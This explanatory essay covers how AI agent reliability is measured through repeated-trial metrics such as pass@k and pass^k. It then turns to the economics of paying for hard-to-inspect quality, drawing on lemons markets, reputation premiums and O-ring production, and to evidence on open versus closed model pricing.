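# Reliability, Thoroughness and Trust in AI Work: What They Are Worth and How They Are Measured

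## What a benchmark score says and what a buyer needs to know

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and developers usually publish a system's average score, the share of tasks it got right, which helps them tell stronger systems from weaker ones. A company that wants to hand over its contract reviews or refund requests also needs to know whether the system will get the same job right next week, what it may have left out, and whether staff will have to redo the work before anyone can use it. These are questions about reliability, thoroughness and trust, and a system can score well on a benchmark while falling short on any of them.

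### How many attempts become one number

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt is a trial, and a grader is the logic that scores the trial. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools. The guide distinguishes the record of what an agent did from the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains the reservation.

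Language models choose their words partly at random, so two trials of the same task can end differently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore gives each task its own probability, ρ, that any trial succeeds. The benchmark score estimates the average of ρ across tasks. A score of 90% could come from a system that succeeds every time on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest, or from one that succeeds about 90% of the time on every task.

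The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants evaluators to separate these two sources of variation. Its *New Report* (February 2026) also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A buyer's own contracts are unlikely to be in the test, so the buyer needs at least the generalized figure, which helps only if those contracts resemble the test questions.

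The economist Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that users need reliability on the task at hand, and that even a correctly calculated average can mislead them about it. Gans pictures a model's knowledge as the pylons of a bridge and its guesses as the planks between them, which sag more the longer they are. If half the planks are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long planks, so the average length underfoot is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that gives each plank equal weight therefore makes the bridge look safer than it is for the person crossing it. Weighting tasks by how often the buyer meets them would remove the distortion, but someone would have to build that test from the buyer's own files.

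### Two hundred supplier contracts

Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI system its 200 supplier contracts and asks for a table of every clause that renews a contract automatically, with the last day to give notice. The table is a work product, meaning a finished piece of work that someone could use or sell. Code changes, research reports and resolved support cases are also work products.

A contract review system is unreliable if it reads a steel supplier's notice period as 90 days on Monday and, given the same file, as 60 days on Tuesday. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), using a definition from an international standard, describes a reliable item as one that does what its users require without breaking down, over a stated period and in stated circumstances. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of AI agents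 into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A consistent system gives the same date each time it reads the file. A robust one also gives that date after small changes, such as when the user asks for the "deadline to cancel" instead of the "notice period". A predictable one signals when it may be wrong, for example by flagging a smudged scan it could barely read. A safe one keeps its failures mild, so that it might misspell a supplier's name but not give a wrong date that ties the company to a bad price for three more years.

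Thoroughness is how much the system found, covered or checked of what it should have. Suppose the table lists 30 renewal clauses, all correct, but the contracts contain 40. The share found, called recall, is 30/40, or 0.75. A reader who sees only the table can't tell that ten clauses are missing. Running the system again won't help if it consistently misses the same ten. For research work, Anthropic's engineers suggest coverage checks, in which the evaluator lists beforehand the key facts a good answer must include. They add that experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, so the list is open to dispute.

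Suppose the table is both correct and complete. The legal department still rereads all 200 contracts because it can't tell that this table is a good one. The department lacks trust, which here means a buyer's willingness to use a work product without redoing it, based on evidence, reputation or someone's liability. This is a narrow version of an older idea. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party. They argue that predictability alone is not enough. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss and keep bad news to themselves.

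Mayer and colleagues had in mind parties with a will of their own. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, carry the idea over to AI. On their account trust requires some risk to the user and an explicit "contract", by which they mean a commitment about how the system will behave. They separate warranted from unwarranted trust, since people can believe in a system whose behaviour they cannot anticipate. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that is right half the time, no better than a coin. If the user finds out for which applicants the model tends to be right, the user has grounds to rely on it there, although its average has not moved. (NIST's "trustworthiness" is a broader term, which also takes in security, privacy and fairness.)

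### Counting repeated attempts

Evaluators who run each task several times can report more than an average. They commonly use three measures. In the table, ρ is a task's true success probability, n is the number of trials, c is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. All averages are taken over tasks.

| Measure | Question | True value | Estimate from trials |
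|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | How often does a single attempt succeed? | average of ρ | average of c/n |
| pass@k | Does at least one of k attempts succeed? | average of 1 − (1 − ρ)^k | average of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) |
| pass^k | Do all k attempts succeed? | average of ρ^k | average of C(c, k)/C(n, k) |

Each estimate is the share of all possible sets of k trials from the n on record in which at least one trial, or every trial, succeeded. With 9 successes in 10 trials of one task and k = 4, the estimate of pass^4 is 126/210, or 0.60. Raising 9/10 to the fourth power is quicker and gives 0.656, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average when n is small.

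Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests in advance pick the best of k attempts. A programmer can often do the same by running the tests, but the manufacturer has no such check for its contracts. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, the engineer Brooker (2026) shows how much the measure can overstate reliability. A twenty-sided die that "passes" on only one face has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. Brooker would keep pass@k for simple tasks with a dependable automatic check and no person waiting on the result.

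For customer service, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k instead, because customers phrase the same request differently and the company wants all of them to get the right answer.

### Three agents that score 90%

Three hypothetical agents each score 90% on a benchmark. The "fixed" agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. The "random" agent solves every task with probability 0.9. The "mixed" agent always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.8.

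| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 0.656 |
| Mixed | 0.90 | 0.9992 | 0.705 |

The last figure for the mixed agent is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁴. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a wide gap between pass@k and pass^k suggests that success depends heavily on chance exploration. The fixed agent has no gap, so retrying a task it has failed never succeeds.

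*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an explainer of a widely copied kind, gives the formula for pass^k as (c/n)^k. Applied to the overall average, this formula would give all three agents 0.656. That is the probability that an agent gets four *different* tasks right when they arrive at random, and it is the same for all three. The agents differ when the same task is repeated. For a given pass@1, pass^k can range from pass@1 raised to the power k, as with the random agent, to pass@1 itself, as with the fixed agent.

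Even a highly accurate system can be unreliable over many attempts. At a pass@1 of 0.99, the chance that every attempt succeeds is between 0.96 and 0.99 for four attempts, but between 0.37 and 0.99 for a hundred. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfectly accurate system would also be reliable, but say this argument has force only near perfect accuracy.

Each agent's value depends on what the buyer knows. Suppose a correct contract review saves the manufacturer $50 and acting on a wrong one costs $600. A buyer who cannot tell which reviews are wrong should decline all three agents, because the expected loss from each is $15 per contract (0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $600 = −$15). Now suppose the buyer knows where each agent fails. If the fixed agent fails only on contracts scanned from paper, the buyer can send it the other 180 and gain $9,000. The mixed agent is worth $5,000, from the 100 contracts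 it always gets right, because the buyer would lose an average of $80 on each of the others. The random agent is still worth nothing, because no group of contracts is safe to give it.

Gans derives the same pattern in a formal model, where a user who can see a tool's local uncertainty gains from using it even though a user who can't see it should refuse the tool. The value of this information depends on how much an error costs. If a wrong review cost only $10, a buyer who didn't know where the fixed agent fails would already make $8,800 from it, and knowing would add $200.

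Buyers who do not know the pattern have one other option, which is to run every contract three times and take the answer that at least two runs share. This changes which agent does best. If correct answers always match, the random agent gets 97.2% right, the mixed agent 94.8% and the fixed agent the same 90% as before. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) turns this into a rule that accepts a task only when the share of runs giving the most common answer passes a threshold. The rule's statistical guarantee covers how often the agent would repeat that answer, not whether the answer is right. If the fixed agent misreads a scanned contract the same way three times, the runs agree on a wrong answer. So a high pass^k is worth most to a buyer who can also find out what the agent gets wrong.

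### Work that nobody reviews

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. An erratic suggestion from a coding tool is a nuisance, but the programmer can delete it, and in brainstorming, variation between runs is welcome. When an unattended agent pays refunds or sends notices to suppliers, no one reviews its output first, and a second attempt cannot recall a notice that has already been sent.

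If an agent that scores 90% reviews 200 contracts unattended, about 20 wrong reviews get through. If a lawyer catches 15 of them, five remain. But the lawyer's time is a checking cost (the time or money needed to find out whether a work product is good enough to use), and how much time it takes depends on the pattern of failure. A lawyer who knows that the fixed agent fails on the scans can check those 20 contracts and skip the other 180. With the random agent, the lawyer must either read all 200 or accept that any of the reviews could be wrong. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted to the US government by Princeton University researchers, likewise argues that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted precautions, and that 90% accuracy may be adequate for assisted use but not for unattended use.

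How accurate an AI system should be is a matter of judgement. In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think unattended, high-stakes work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering. A refund desk could probably accept lower accuracy if its mistakes are small and reversible.

This leaves open whether buyers pay more for dependable work than for an alternative with a similar benchmark score, and whether anyone can measure dependability well enough to price it.

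Economic theory gives reasons to expect a premium, and prices, usage figures and surveys show whether one exists. The evidence on measurement comes from repeated-run tests, audits of benchmarks, tests for omissions, expert judgements of finished work, and controlled trials of people checking that work. Records from systems in use show which failures get through, and refunds, guarantees and insurance show where someone has agreed to pay for those failures.

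## Economic theory: why quality that is hard to inspect commands a higher price

In economic models of hidden quality, good products can disappear from a market because buyers won't pay for quality they cannot see. In other markets, sellers of good products can charge well above their costs for years and keep their customers. The outcome depends in large part on how soon buyers discover bad work and how much time or money they must spend looking for it.

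### Good cars that nobody sells

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its main example. A car's owner learns over time whether it is a good car or a "lemon". Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which raises the share of lemons among the cars on sale and pushes the price down further.

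In Akerlof's numerical example, no cars are sold at all. The quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell, so the average car on sale has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, and nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because owners of the better cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only ¾p to a buyer. If both sides could see quality, and buyers had enough money, trade would create an average gain of half a unit per car. Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose.

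A similar problem arises when buyers judge each seller by the average for its whole class. If legal departments judge every contract-review tool by the general reputation of AI contract review, a vendor that halves its error rate improves that reputation slightly and gains little itself.

The comparison with cars is limited because a car's seller knows whether it is bad, while an AI vendor often can't tell whether a particular review is wrong, even if it knows its overall error rate from its own tests. Akerlof notes that when the buyer and seller have the same estimate of quality, they still trade, at a price based on the expected quality. The lemons problem is therefore more likely to arise between careful and careless vendors than between one vendor's good and bad outputs.

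Akerlof also lists institutions that counter the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. Chain restaurants cluster along American highways because travellers don't know the local places, while residents can usually find something they prefer. A merchant who can recognise good cars and vouch for them can earn up to the difference between what owners and buyers think the cars are worth.

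### When the buyer finds out

Phillip Nelson (1970) separated search goods, which buyers can inspect before buying, from experience goods, which they have to try. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. The usual examples of credence goods are repairs and medical treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how customers can still worry after a repair that they paid for work that was unnecessary or never done.

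The manufacturer's table of renewal clauses has qualities of each kind. Anyone can see before paying whether it has the right columns. The manufacturer discovers a wrong notice date when a supplier rejects a late cancellation, perhaps a year later. It may never discover that a clause is missing, because the contract renews, the price looks normal and nobody asks whether it could have cancelled.

The manufacturer could pay a second lawyer to read all 200 contracts, which would reveal even the missing clauses. Whether something is a credence good therefore depends partly on the cost of an audit. If a thorough audit became cheap enough, the table would be close to a search good.

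### The price that keeps a seller honest

Adam Smith thought that goldsmiths earned high wages partly because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981) cite Smith's remark in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* and work out when a higher price is enough to keep a seller honest.

They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers care only about money, and that buyers share information perfectly, so a seller who cheats one customer loses them all. Even this threat fails under ordinary competition, which pushes the price down to cost. An honest seller then makes no profit on future sales and has nothing to lose when the customers leave. Buyers foresee the cheating and offer only the price of the lowest quality they can recognise, so nobody makes anything better. Good quality survives only if the price is far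 enough above the costs a seller could recover by closing down. The seller then has future profits to protect.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the exact price. Let c(q) be the cost of producing quality q, q0 the lowest quality on the market and r the interest rate per period. Buyers judge a seller by the quality it delivered last period. A seller with a reputation for quality q can keep it up forever, or cut quality to q0 once, charge the old price and leave:

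- profit from staying honest: [(1 + r)/r] × [p(q) − c(q)]
- profit from cheating once: p(q) − c(q0)

Honesty pays at least as well when p(q) ≥ c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)]. Competition keeps the price from going higher. A newcomer has no reputation and must sell good work at the price of the worst for one period, losing c(q) − c(q0). If the price were above this minimum, newcomers would accept that loss and enter. The price therefore settles at

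p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q0)].

The last term is the premium. It repays the loss the seller took while building its reputation, so the seller makes no excess profit over its whole life. The abstract of the published article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), gives the premium the same two functions, deterring cuts in quality and repaying investment in reputation.

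Slow detection raises the premium because a cheat can collect the high price for longer. If buyers learn about quality n periods late, r in the formula becomes (1 + r)^n − 1. If buyers instead fail to observe true quality with probability γ each period, and leave the seller's reputation unchanged when they fail, r becomes r/(1 − γ).

Suppose a careful contract review costs $10 to produce, a careless one costs $2, and the interest rate is 1% a month.

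| How buyers discover careless work | Premium | Price of a careful review |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | $0.08 | $10.08 |
| After 12 months | $1.01 | $11.01 |
| After 36 months | $3.45 | $13.45 |
| 10% chance each month | $0.80 | $10.80 |
| 1% chance each month | $8.00 | $18.00 |

Klein and Leffler add that the premium must rise if buyers share information badly, if they forget, or if new, uninformed buyers keep arriving. A minimum quality standard lowers it. If the worst review on the market cost $6 to produce instead of $2, a seller who cheated would save half as much, and every premium in the table would halve. Shapiro weighs this benefit against the harm to buyers who wanted the cheap product.

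The formula is harder to apply when higher quality doesn't cost more per unit. Some AI reliability does cost more per unit, for example when the vendor runs each task several times or has a person review the output. Other reliability comes from training, which the vendor pays for in advance. Once it has a well-trained model, the vendor saves almost nothing by doing one review badly, but it may be tempted to move customers to a cheaper model without telling them. Vendors also have to recover the cost of training, and they can't get that money back by closing down. Klein and Leffler point out that such sunk costs can raise even an ordinary competitive price far enough above recoverable costs to keep a seller honest. A high price for a dependable AI system may therefore include no separate payment for honesty.

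### The most a buyer would pay

Shapiro's schedule gives the price a seller needs. The price a buyer will pay depends on how much damage errors do and how much it costs to catch them. Suppose an undetected error costs the buyer $2,000. System A errs on 5% of tasks and system B on 1%, so the expected loss per task is $100 with A and $20 with B. If the buyer can't check the work, B is worth up to $80 more per task.

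Suppose someone can check a task for $30 and catch 90% of the errors. Ignoring repair costs, checked work from A costs the buyer $30 plus a tenth of $100, or $40. Unchecked work from B still costs $20. The buyer would then pay at most $20 extra for B, even though B makes as few errors as before.

If work has an error rate e and each error causes a loss L, the expected cost of leaving it unchecked is eL. A check that costs k and catches a share d of the errors changes the expected cost to k + (1 − d)eL. Checking therefore saves money when k is less than deL, which is $90 for A and $18 for B.

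| Cost of a check | Expected cost with A | Expected cost with B | Most the buyer would pay extra for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15, checked | $7, checked | $8 |
| $30 | $40, checked | $20, unchecked | $20 |
| $60 | $70, checked | $20, unchecked | $50 |
| Over $90 | $100, unchecked | $20, unchecked | $80 |

When a check costs $5, the buyer checks both systems, and B's remaining advantage is that fewer errors get past the checker. When a check costs between $18 and $90, each additional dollar of cost adds a dollar to the premium.

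The cost of checking includes the reader's pay, the time spent finding the source documents and any delay to the work. To judge whether a check is worth that cost, a buyer also needs to know what share of errors it catches. A lawyer who compares each row of the table with its contract will find wrong dates but not clauses the table omits. If a $30 check caught only 30% of the errors, it would save $30 on A, no more than the check costs, and the premium for B would be back at $80. Buyers therefore have more reason to pay for thoroughness than for correct dates, provided they have some evidence that the work is thorough.

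The premium shrinks to almost nothing in several situations. If a check costs under $20 and catches every error, the premium falls to zero, since the buyer can get perfect work from either system. If an error costs $100 instead of $2,000, B is worth at most $4 more. If errors show up the same day and cost $20 to fix, B is worth at most $0.80 more. Repair costs can also raise the premium. If fixing an error caught in A's work costs another $200, the expected cost of A with the $30 check rises by $9, and the limit on B's premium rises from $20 to $29.

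The most extra a buyer will pay must also cover what the seller needs. Suppose B produces the $10 review from the earlier example and A produces the $2 one, which sells at cost. B's price must then exceed A's by $8 plus the reputation premium. A buyer whose check costs $30 will pay up to $20 extra, which is enough to cover both amounts in every row of the earlier table. A buyer whose check costs $5 will pay only $8 extra, which covers the added production cost but leaves nothing for the premium, so no honest seller of B can serve that buyer.

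All this assumes that the buyer knows the error rates. Suppose a vendor promises B, but the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the system is A. Without a usable check, the promise is worth $40 instead of $80. With the $30 check, it is worth only $4, because the buyer would check this system too. Careful vendors then can't recover their extra $8 cost, so Akerlof's problem returns.

The calculation also treats each avoided error as worth the same amount. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) instead assume that each buyer has a minimum quality, below which the buyer pays nothing. A small improvement can then be worth a great deal to a buyer if it brings the system up to that minimum, but nothing to a buyer who was already satisfied. They measure quality by how well a model predicts text, and they assume buyers can see whether it is good enough. Their theory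 explains why buyers might pay more for a better system, but it does not address quality that is hard to inspect.

### One mistake in a chain of tasks

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because one kind of component, its O-rings, failed in cold weather. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident to introduce a model in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. With n tasks, expected output is

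E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where k is capital, α sets how strongly capital affects output, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Because the qualities multiply, halving q in two tasks cuts output by 75%.

If a failure at any step ruins the work, a ten-step job succeeds 60% of the time when each step is 95% reliable and 90% of the time when each step is 99% reliable. For a fifty-step job, the figures are 8% and 61%. Kremer shows that wages would reflect this difference. Leaving capital aside, workers in ten-task firms who are 99% reliable at each task would earn about 51% more than workers who are 95% reliable, although they are only about 4% more reliable at each task.

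The value of making one step more reliable also depends on how reliable the other steps are. If a $10,000 product takes ten steps and nine of them are 99% reliable, raising the last from 95% to 99% adds about $365 in expected value. If the other nine are 80% reliable, it adds about $54. Firms that already make few mistakes will therefore outbid others for reliable workers, so in Kremer's model, workers of similar quality end up together. Likewise, a buyer who runs a careful operation should pay more for a dependable AI system than a careless buyer would.

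Kremer's result depends on the assumption that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, but with AI they sometimes can. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised the hypothetical random agent from 90% to 97.2%, though it did not help the fixed agent, which repeats its mistakes.

Checks between steps also make reliability at each step less valuable. If a test catches every failure immediately and the system can try again, ten steps at 95% reliability take about 10.5 attempts on average, and the finished job is sound. The premium for 99% reliability then falls to the price of half an attempt or less. If a failed step destroys the work, Kremer finds that the most reliable workers belong at the end of the chain, because mistakes there waste the most. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

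Kremer also considers employers who see skill only through an imperfect test score. These employers base pay partly on the average skill of all workers, so each worker gains less from improving and invests too little in skill. AI developers may face the same weak incentive if buyers see only a noisy benchmark score.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea of a weak link to AI. They cite work by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in which automation brings explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production, and argue that the last weak link will be human verification. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Their model gives each task two costs:

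- cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]
- cost to verify = w × t / S

H stands for the task's complexity, K for computing power, and A and P for public and private knowledge. In the second formula, w is the value of an expert's time, t is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. Doubling computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. The delay t ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler reports to years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost of verifying, but more experienced experts also charge more, and their fees may rise faster than their speed.

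Firms can automate a task profitably if automating it costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it if verification costs less than the budget for checking. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

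As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top row, while people's capacity to check them grows slowly. Catalini and colleagues expect more and more work to fall in the Runaway Risk Zone, where firms deploy AI without checking it because they keep the savings while others bear part of the damage.

For example, suppose a lawyer who makes no mistakes reviews a contract for $50. System A does it for $3 but errs 5% of the time. Each undetected error does $2,000 of damage, of which the company bears only $600. Checking the system's review costs $30 and catches 90% of the errors.

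| Option | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $50 | $50 |
| A, checked | $36 | $43 |
| A, unchecked | $33 | $103 |

Skipping the check saves the company $3 but costs everyone together $60. If the company had to pay for the full damage, it would check. Catalini and colleagues expect profits to shift towards firms that can verify AI work or take on liability for it, while the price of the work falls towards the cost of computing. On this view, the buyer pays the premium for assurance, and the model's provider may earn little of it.

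The prediction depends heavily on how Catalini and colleagues define verification. When a check becomes measurable, as when a unit test can show whether code works, they count it as execution. This is partly why human verification stays scarce in their model. In practice, every such test lowers the buyer's checking cost. Catalini and colleagues do warn against having AI check AI, since the two may share blind spots and produce false confidence. How much this matters depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, which the cost formulas don't include.

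Their "measurability gap" can also understate the risk. It is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If both shares are 60%, the gap is zero. But as few as 20% of all tasks might be in both groups, which would leave 40% that are cheap to automate and too costly to verify.

### When a high price is a poor guide to quality

*High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) explains when a buyer can reasonably treat a high price as evidence of good work.

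A high price loses some sales, and each lost sale hurts a seller of bad work more if that work costs less to produce, because the seller gives up a larger margin. At a price of $40, a seller whose review costs $2 to produce loses $38 on each lost sale, while one whose review costs $10 loses $30. The careless seller therefore has more reason to cut its price. But if B's better record comes entirely from training and both systems cost $5 to run, each seller loses $35 and this difference disappears. The signal also fades as more buyers learn which product is good. The good product's price then comes down, so a falling price need not mean falling quality.

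Buyers also need some idea of the seller's costs, a problem Rasmusen and Perri (2000) address in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*. With a 1% monthly chance of discovery, a price of $18 was enough to keep a seller honest when a careful review cost $10. If careful work costs $17 instead, the price would have to be $32, and a seller charging $18 would earn more by cheating. A buyer who sees only the $18 price can't distinguish the two cases. Klein and Leffler suggest that sellers respond by visibly spending money on things that would lose their value if customers left, such as brand advertising.

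Reputation rewards good work only after a delay. Shapiro (1982) examines this weakness in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, where sellers who must set their quality once and for all therefore choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it. AI vendors also replace their models often. If a missed clause takes three years to surface, the vendor may by then be selling a different model, and the old model's record is a weak guide to the new one. Buyers can still punish the company unless it can start again under another name, a possibility Klein and Leffler rule out by assumption. A high price is better evidence of quality when a vendor has sold the same kind of work under the same name for longer than its mistakes take to surface.

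## Prices, usage and surveys: what buyers pay and what they say

Developers sell much of their AI by the token, a fragment of text usually a few characters long. They charge a posted price per million tokens for both the text a company's software sends to a model and the text it gets back. These prices and the models' benchmark scores are public. If buyers pay extra for dependable work, some models should cost more than others with the same scores and still keep their customers.

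Economists have found a large gap of this kind between closed and open models. Only the developer and its partners can run a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude. Developers of open models, such as China's DeepSeek, publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models or sell access to them.

### Equal scores, unequal prices

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. They checked many of their findings against records of business customers on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They measured quality with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks. For 152 models on sale in December 2025, they estimated how price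 varied with this score, whether the model was open, and a few technical features.

Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score. The estimate ranges from 85% to 91%, depending on what else the calculation holds constant. The score alone explains only a tenth of the variation in log prices, and prices can differ up to 100-fold between models with similar scores. In the 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the discount at about 90%.

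Yet open models handled a minority of the tokens. Their share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. (The paper's introduction puts the share "consistently below 30%", which its own weekly figures contradict for the summer.)

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied the same marketplace from May to September 2025. Closed models had about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue, and cost roughly six times as much per token as open models. Open models scored about 90% as high on a test of PhD-level science questions. These shares are approximate, because the two teams disagree about how popular open models were that summer. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures for open models stay between 15% and 30%.

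Some buyers passed up a model that was cheaper and scored higher on tests. Qwen 235B, an open model, got 75% on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 67% and cost $2.00, but developers used it far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same price and scores. If every buyer who could have switched to a better and cheaper open model had done so, the average price on OpenRouter would have fallen by about 70%. Nagle and Yue extend this to a saving of $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025, but that assumes other buyers behave like OpenRouter's customers, and OpenRouter has only about 1% of the market. They also note that buyers could have made some of the saving by moving to newer closed models, so part of it reflects slowness to update.

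The price gap comes partly from price competition among sellers. Sixteen companies sold DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. A low price for an open model therefore doesn't show that buyers think poorly of it. The evidence for a premium is that buyers kept paying for closed models when open models with the same scores cost much less.

This may be a premium for dependability. The investor Tunguz (2025) writes in a post that closed providers "retain pricing power for mission-critical applications", while open models take the volume from customers who care about cost. Developments in 2026 fit part of that explanation.

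### Most of the tokens moved, most of the money didn't

By June 2026, open models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that Tunguz could classify as open or closed. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most used models in the week to 22 November were Chinese. Those six processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and the three American models processed 19 trillion. These figures are grouped by the models' nationality, and not every Chinese model is open. They also exclude tokens that developers sell directly.

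The spending figures come from Vercel, whose "gateway" connects its customers' applications to many models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June, its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* covers July, and Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) covers August. The last column of the table is calculated from the two shares. If open models have 56% of tokens and 14% of spending, a closed token costs on average (86/44) ÷ (14/56), or about eight, times as much as an open one.

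| Platform and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Closed price ÷ open price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% | 6 | Nagle and Yue |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | over 9 | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | about 8 | Kitson |

The finding that most tokens go to closed models is therefore out of date, but most of the money still went to them in August, when Anthropic alone received 64% of spending on Vercel's gateway.

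Much of the growth in open model use seems to come from new work. Weekly volume on OpenRouter grew from 7.2 trillion tokens in late November 2025 to 210 trillion a year later. If closed models' share fell from 75% to 31% over that year (the 31% is from June and may have changed since), their volume still grew about twelvefold. But in some kinds of work, buyers did replace one model with another. On Vercel's gateway in July, Google's share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half, and DeepSeek's more than tripled.

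Buyers send large amounts of work to cheap models but still pay much higher prices for some work. They may be reserving the expensive models for work where mistakes have serious consequences, or for work that is harder. The prices are consistent with both explanations.

Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* favours the costly-mistakes explanation under the heading "Spend follows the cost of being wrong", but its figures for April 2026 support it only weakly. Coding agents accounted for 22% of spending and 20% of tokens, and personal assistants for 20% of spending and 40% of tokens, which fits the explanation. However, back-office agents accounted for 6% of spending and 15% of tokens, so buyers paid less per token for them than for personal assistants, even though an error in a company's records would usually cost more than a clumsy reply from an assistant. Buyers also paid more per token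 for education tools than for coding agents.

### How much of a price does capability explain?

Economists often use hedonic regression to study what buyers pay for a particular quality. For example, they relate rents to floor area, location and age across thousands of listings for flats to estimate how much an extra square metre adds. The remainder, the part of a flat's rent that the measured features don't explain, might reflect a good view or a careless tenant who overpaid.

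Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applies the method to AI models:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + remainder

The coefficient β, the price gradient, measures how steeply price rises with capability. A premium for reliability would be in the part of the price that capability doesn't explain, but if reliable models also score higher on capability, β would include some of that premium.

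Zhu set out to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper, using the month effects. The study combines 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year in the main estimate, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Individual models' prices fell by only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

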